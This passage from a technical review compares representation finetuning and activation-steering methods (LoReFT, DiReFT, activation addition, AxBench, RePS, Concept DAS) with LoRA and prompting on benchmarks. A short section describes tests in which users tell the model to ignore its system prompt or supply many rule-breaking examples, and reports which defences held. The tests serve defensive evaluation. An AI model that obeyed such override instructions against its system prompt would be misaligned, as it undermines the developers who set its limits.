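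In a more direct test, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write texts of a requested length, from under 500 words to 20,000 or more. They expected prompt-only adapters to lose their effect as the text went on, so that the model would return to its original behavior. This did not happen with prompt-only LoRA, which followed the requested lengths about as well as ordinary LoRA.

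Prompt-only DiReFT made the model write far too much, whatever length the user had requested, and its long texts were worse than the untrained model's. DiReFT on all tokens did not have this problem. Raising the rank of the prompt-only version from 16 to 128 didn't help. On requests for 2,000 words or more, over 70 per cent of the answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

One possible reason was that LoRA can directly change how the attention heads compute their keys and values, while DiReFT influences them only through the residual stream. To test this, the researchers limited LoRA to the MLPs, and it still worked. They now suspect that LoRA reshapes how the model encodes the prompt, whereas DiReFT adds a fixed signal. But in DiReFT's formula, the edit depends on the vector it changes, so it isn't fixed. The cause remains unknown, and simple fading doesn't explain either method's results.

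### Combining ReFT with LoRA

In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) compared LoRA and LoReFT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage. After 20 passes through the training data with the chat version of Llama-2 7B, LoRA answered 85.05 per cent correctly and LoReFT 83.36 per cent. LoRA took nearly seven hours and LoReFT a little over two. However, Hill used LoReFT with rank 4 at a single layer, whereas the 2024 paper recommends starting with all layers. The comparison therefore shows how well a very small edit can perform, but it is not a fair test of LoReFT against LoRA.

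Hill proposes training a LoRA, merging it into the weights, and then training a LoReFT edit on the result. Three passes with each method took 83 minutes and scored 85.17 per cent. Hill describes the combination as strongly synergistic, but it answered about four more of the 3,270 test questions correctly than 20 passes of LoRA did. Hill reports no score for three passes of LoRA alone, so the combination may have saved time only because LoRA did not need 20 passes.

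### Uses outside language models

The LoReFT formula can edit any vector, so researchers have also applied it to other kinds of network. In *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. To adapt a trained network to new data that differs from its training data, they freeze the network and edit only the representations of the nodes about which its predictions are least certain. Because the new data has no labels, they train the edit by hiding some of the nodes' features and having the network reconstruct them, and by rewarding confident predictions. They report consistent improvements on five datasets.

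In continual learning, a model is trained on a series of tasks and should learn each one without forgetting the earlier ones. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, applied LoReFT to an image classifier for this purpose. They train the edit on the first task, then freeze it along with the rest of the network. For each later task, they only add the average hidden vector of each new class, and the classifier compares new images with these averages.

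When the network had to recognise a growing number of classes, LoReFT averaged 91.3 per cent accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100, compared with 90.7 for adapters and 87.6 for the untouched network. When the number of CIFAR-100 training images varied most between classes, it averaged 89.4 per cent, against 87.0 for the next best method. But on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, its accuracy after the last task was 49.1 per cent, slightly below the untouched network's 49.4.

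Luo and colleagues credit these results to editing representations instead of weights, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Later tasks cannot overwrite a frozen edit, but they couldn't overwrite a frozen LoRA either, and the experiment didn't test one. The scores mainly measure how well an edit learned on the first few classes carries over to the rest. This transfer needed very little capacity. In a version of the CIFAR-100 test with larger tasks, an edit at one layer averaged 92.0 per cent and edits at all twelve layers averaged 92.2.

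## Learned interventions for steering a model's behaviour

Developers can also edit hidden representations to push a model towards a topic or trait, whatever the user asks. Most methods for this add a steering vector v, multiplied by a steering factor α that sets its strength:

h ← h + αv

The methods differ mainly in how they find v and which tokens they edit.

### Vectors from contrasting prompts

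Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs two prompts and no training:

1. Choose a contrasting pair, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Subtract the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors and multiply the difference by a chosen strength.
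4. Run the model on the user's prompt and add the result at the same layer, at as many positions as the pair has tokens.

With this edit, a model that had continued "I hate you because" with an insult wrote a declaration of love instead. In GPT-2 XL, applying a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

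Activation addition also lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an older Meta model, from 0.134 to 0.112, whereas a prompt raised it to 0.200. But OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so prompting was easy to beat. Steering made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 8.9 to 13.8.

Later methods usually take the difference between averages over many examples, as with persona vectors, and add it at every token. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that, with the intervention held fixed, changing the hidden representations used to compute the steering vector substantially changed how often steering worked. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to show the behaviour, not from text that already contained it.

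### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning. The concepts came from published labels for the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions. For each concept, another language model wrote 72 answers containing it, and the researchers paired these with 72 ordinary answers.

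To test each method, the steered model was given ten everyday instructions per concept. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score 0. For steering methods, five of the instructions were used to choose the best of 14 strengths, and the other five to calculate the reported score.

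The benchmark also measures detection, the ability to tell whether a text contains the concept. The score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering, 2B, layer 10 | Steering, 9B, layer 20 | Steering, average of all sites | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.741 | – |
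| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | – | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.602 | 0.615 | – |
| Rank-1 ReFT | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Trained vector, fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.912 |

(Full fine-tuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

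The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly but is nearly useless for steering. When the researchers used the labelled examples to pick a better sparse autoencoder feature for each concept, average detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

Rank-1 ReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction w of length 1 to do both jobs. For each token's vector hᵢ, it computes a detection score and then edits the vector:

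aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

hᵢ ← hᵢ + m w

The number m is the average of the k highest detection scores in the text. If k is 2 and the two highest scores are 3 and 5, the method adds 4w at every token. Training maximises the likelihood of answers that contain the concept, and penalises detection scores outside the top k so that only a few tokens score highly. After training, the developer steers by adding αw, as with any other steering vector.

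### Were sparse autoencoders treated fairly?

AxBench took its concepts from the autoencoders' own feature labels, which should favour the autoencoders. But a language model wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. If a label is wrong, its feature may steer the model well towards something else and still score 0.

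In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them with the tags users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features then worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA for several sites, though still less well than prompting.

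The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected features that fit their labels, while AxBench gave LoRA a fixed list of concepts. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them too. The result still shows that poor labels caused much of the original failure. It is less useful to a developer who has already chosen a concept, since the autoencoder may have no good feature for it.

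### Training on preferences

The trained vector at the bottom of the AxBench table has almost the same form as vectors that later did well. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the steering factor at random during training and tuned the other settings carefully. They kept the same training goal, maximising the likelihood of the target answers, and the score at layer 10 of the smaller model rose from 0.072 to 0.663.

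They then replaced that goal with reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each training example has an instruction, an ordinary answer y, and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept. RePS trains the vector so that the model prefers yᶜ when the vector is added and y when its direction is removed:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p₊(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p₊(y)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p₋(y) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p₋(yᶜ)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

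- p₊ is the probability the model gives to an answer with the vector added, and p₋ is the probability with its direction removed.
- |y| and |yᶜ| are the answers' lengths in tokens, so neither answer gains an advantage by being short.
- β⁺ is max(log p(y) − log p(yᶜ), 1), where p is the unmodified model's probability. If the two log-probabilities are −50 and −58, β⁺ is 8, which gives the unlikely steered answer more weight. β⁻ is the same with the answers exchanged.
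- σ is the sigmoid function, so the loss falls as each Δ grows.

The removal step subtracts a vector's component along the steering direction only if that component is positive. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so they use negative steering factors instead.

An earlier method, BiPO, scores each answer relative to its probability under the unmodified model. Wu and colleagues argue that this holds the steered model too close to its normal behaviour. The unmodified model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, for example. RePS uses the unmodified model only to set the weights β⁺ and β⁻.

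| Model and layer | Prompting | BiPO vector | Likelihood-trained vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

RePS beat prompting on the smallest model. It closed about 36 per cent of the remaining gap to prompting on the 9-billion-parameter model, but only 4 and 13 per cent on the two largest. Better training with the ordinary likelihood objective accounts for more of the progress since AxBench than the RePS objective does. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.630 for rank-1 ReFT to 0.788 with likelihood training, and then to 0.892 with RePS.

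More flexible edits did not help on the larger models. With RePS on Gemma-3-27B, the single vector scored 1.269, rank-4 LoRA 0.982 and rank-4 LoReFT 0.436. Wu and colleagues think a longer search for good settings might raise the two lower scores.

### Keeping a concept out

A negative steering factor makes a model avoid a concept. Under ordinary conditions, prompting was also better than steering at this, scoring 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B. Steering did better when the user tried to override the restriction.

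For this test, Wu and colleagues used 20 concepts that a program can check, similar to the formatting rules developers put in system prompts, and added user instructions to ignore the system prompt. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.135 for one placed after it. Prompts placed before the message gave less protection on larger models, perhaps because larger models are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

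In a different attack, the user's message contained many examples of answers that broke the rules. The vector did much better than a system prompt placed before the message, but only about as well as one placed after it.

### Matching the model's own predictions

Likelihood training and RePS both reward the steered model for reproducing the exact words of target answers written by another model. *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (Bao, 2026) describes an alternative, Concept DAS, which returns to interchange interventions and takes its training signal from the model being steered.

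The base input b is an ordinary request. The source input c adds an instruction to include the concept. Concept DAS swaps the source's value along a learned direction into the base run, then compares the model's predictions for each next token with its predictions when it reads c directly:

loss = average over tokens of JS( p(· | b, y₁…yₖ₋₁, with the swap), p(· | c, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The target answer y still comes from another model, but y only provides the text on which to compare the predictions.

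Suppose the model, when given the instruction, assigns "bridge" a probability of 60 per cent and "river" 40 per cent. If the written answer says "bridge", likelihood training pushes the probability of "bridge" towards 100 per cent. Concept DAS makes no further changes once the swap produces the original 60 and 40 per cent.

Bao considers this more faithful because the swap has to reproduce what the model itself tends to do. A model asked which country New York is in might answer "the United States" or "America", and training on a fixed label would treat only one of them as right. Bao reports that Concept DAS steers effectively while preserving general abilities, and compares it to distilling a prompt into a vector. On that view, the objective gives no reason to expect steering to outperform prompting, because a perfect match would make the steered model behave exactly like the prompted one.

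"Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than in causal abstraction, where the result of a swap must match an algorithm's prediction. Bao shows the difference with a multiple-choice question. The base prompt labels its options A to D, and the right answer is C. The source prompt lists the same options in another order, labelled E to H, and the right answer is F, the second option. If a swap transfers only the position of the right answer, the base run should now answer B. But B is not an option in the source prompt, so the model gives it almost no probability on that prompt, and training the direction to match those predictions is not useful. Ordinary DAS avoids the problem because its label comes from the algorithm.

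Bao tested this on Gemma-2-2B with tasks from MIB. The table gives the IIA at the best layer, with the average over all layers in brackets.

| Variable | Concept DAS | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, simple questions | 95 (89) | 97 (95) | 100 (61) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 97 (93) | 94 (88) | 100 (63) |
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (63) | 93 (77) | 77 (44) |
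| Answer position, science questions | 61 (42) | 88 (76) | 74 (43) |
| Carried digit in addition | 31 (27) | 35 (31) | 35 (29) |

Concept DAS is about as good as DAS at finding the answer letter, which appears directly in the output. It does much worse at finding the answer's position, which is an intermediate step, and on science questions even at its best layer it does worse than swapping the whole vector. Bao first presented the method as a way of locating causal variables, but changed that description after discussions with reviewers.

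Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, match what a prompt does inside the model instead of its final predictions. They run the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtract the hidden representations. The difference is large at some tokens and close to zero at others, so a vector added equally everywhere is a poor imitation of a prompt. Their edit lets the strength depend on the token:

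h ← h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

Here z is the steering direction, while w and b determine how strongly to apply it. One version trains all three to reproduce the prompted model's hidden representations, using only answers in which the prompt worked. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method outperforms existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially among coherent answers, and compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

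### Steering only the prompt

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* used short versions of MMLU and GSM8K to measure how steering affects a model's other abilities, which AxBench scores do not cover. It also tested a vector that acts on only a few prompt tokens. In its search over which tokens to use, the first two and last two worked best.

The method learns the steering factor α together with the direction v. Earlier methods chose a factor for each concept by generating hundreds of trial answers. Joint training is delicate because the edit is the product αv, so a large step in one increases the effect of every step in the other. The researchers derived a rule from how training behaves as models get wider. For hidden vectors of n numbers, α should start at around √n and the entries of v at around 1/√n, with learning rates in the same proportions.

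With preference training, the prompt-only vector scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B in AxBench. A vector trained the same way but applied at every token scored 0.769, 0.886 and 0.982. Prompting scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060, slightly below the prompt-only vector on the largest model.

The effect on GSM8K was far larger. The table gives the percentage of maths problems the model solved while steered towards an unrelated concept, averaged over 50 concepts. The steering score for the same answers is in brackets.

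| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 (1.03) | 88.6 (1.33) | 93.4 (1.47) |
| Vector at every token | 5.6 (0.70) | 4.2 (0.75) | 6.9 (0.90) |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.3 (0.39) | 66.8 (0.58) | 79.2 (1.08) |

Applying the steering vector at every token left the models almost unable to solve these problems. Applying it only to the prompt recovered 61, 70 and 80 per cent of the loss, from the smallest model to the largest. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.0 to 39.2 per cent with the vector at every token, and to 59.2 per cent with the vector only on the prompt.

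Some of the recovery on the two Gemma models probably comes from weaker steering. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long, and four edited tokens had much less influence on whether the concept appeared. On Qwen the prompt-only vector did better on both measures, which is a real improvement. Prompting still beat it on both measures in all three models.

Restricting the vector to the prompt also makes it somewhat less resistant to attack. When users asked the model to leave the concept out, vectors applied at every token at full strength were the most robust, and prompting was the least. At 80 or 50 per cent strength, the every-token vectors still balanced robustness and ability less well than the prompt-only vectors did.

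The researchers say that ordinary vectors, including differences of means, cannot just be moved to a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ. However, in *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) applied difference-of-means vectors to between one and five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Across four models, they found that this often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more of the model's general ability than full steering did.

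The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks differ. Zhu and Zhu steered refusal, sentiment, politeness and answer format. Once a model has written "Sorry", it can continue refusing without further steering, whereas AxBench might require it to mention biochemical compounds in an answer about something else. But the effect of early steering does not always depend on the opening words. In Zhu and Zhu's maths tests, steering at the end of the prompt still affected the format of the final answer after long reasoning.

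### Steering, prompting or changing the weights

Prompting is the better default for a developer who wants a model to discuss a topic or adopt a style. It usually scores higher, does less damage and needs no training. Jørgensen and Hansen call the comparison somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow prompts, but that training is also why prompting is so useful in practice. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see more value in it for research than for products.

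*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting when the target behaviour was broad, but fell further behind as the target became more specific. This may explain why steering looked strong in early work on sentiment but weak on AxBench's narrow concepts.

Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when an instruction conflicts with another influence, such as a user trying to override the system prompt, as in the RePS experiments, or the model's own tendencies. Zhu and Zhu found that prompting was better at making models put a final answer in a box, which they seem likely to do anyway, while steering was better at making them write it in plain text.

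Steering is easier to undo than a weight update, and Ostermann and colleagues also rate it highly for specificity, meaning that it changes little besides the intended behaviour. For vectors applied at every token, that rating is hard to reconcile with the GSM8K results. Well-trained vectors now score higher than LoRA on AxBench, but each method had at most 144 short examples per concept and only had to add a theme to answers the model could already write. The AxBench scores are therefore weak evidence about tasks that require a new skill, such as the arithmetic on which LoRA beat LoReFT.
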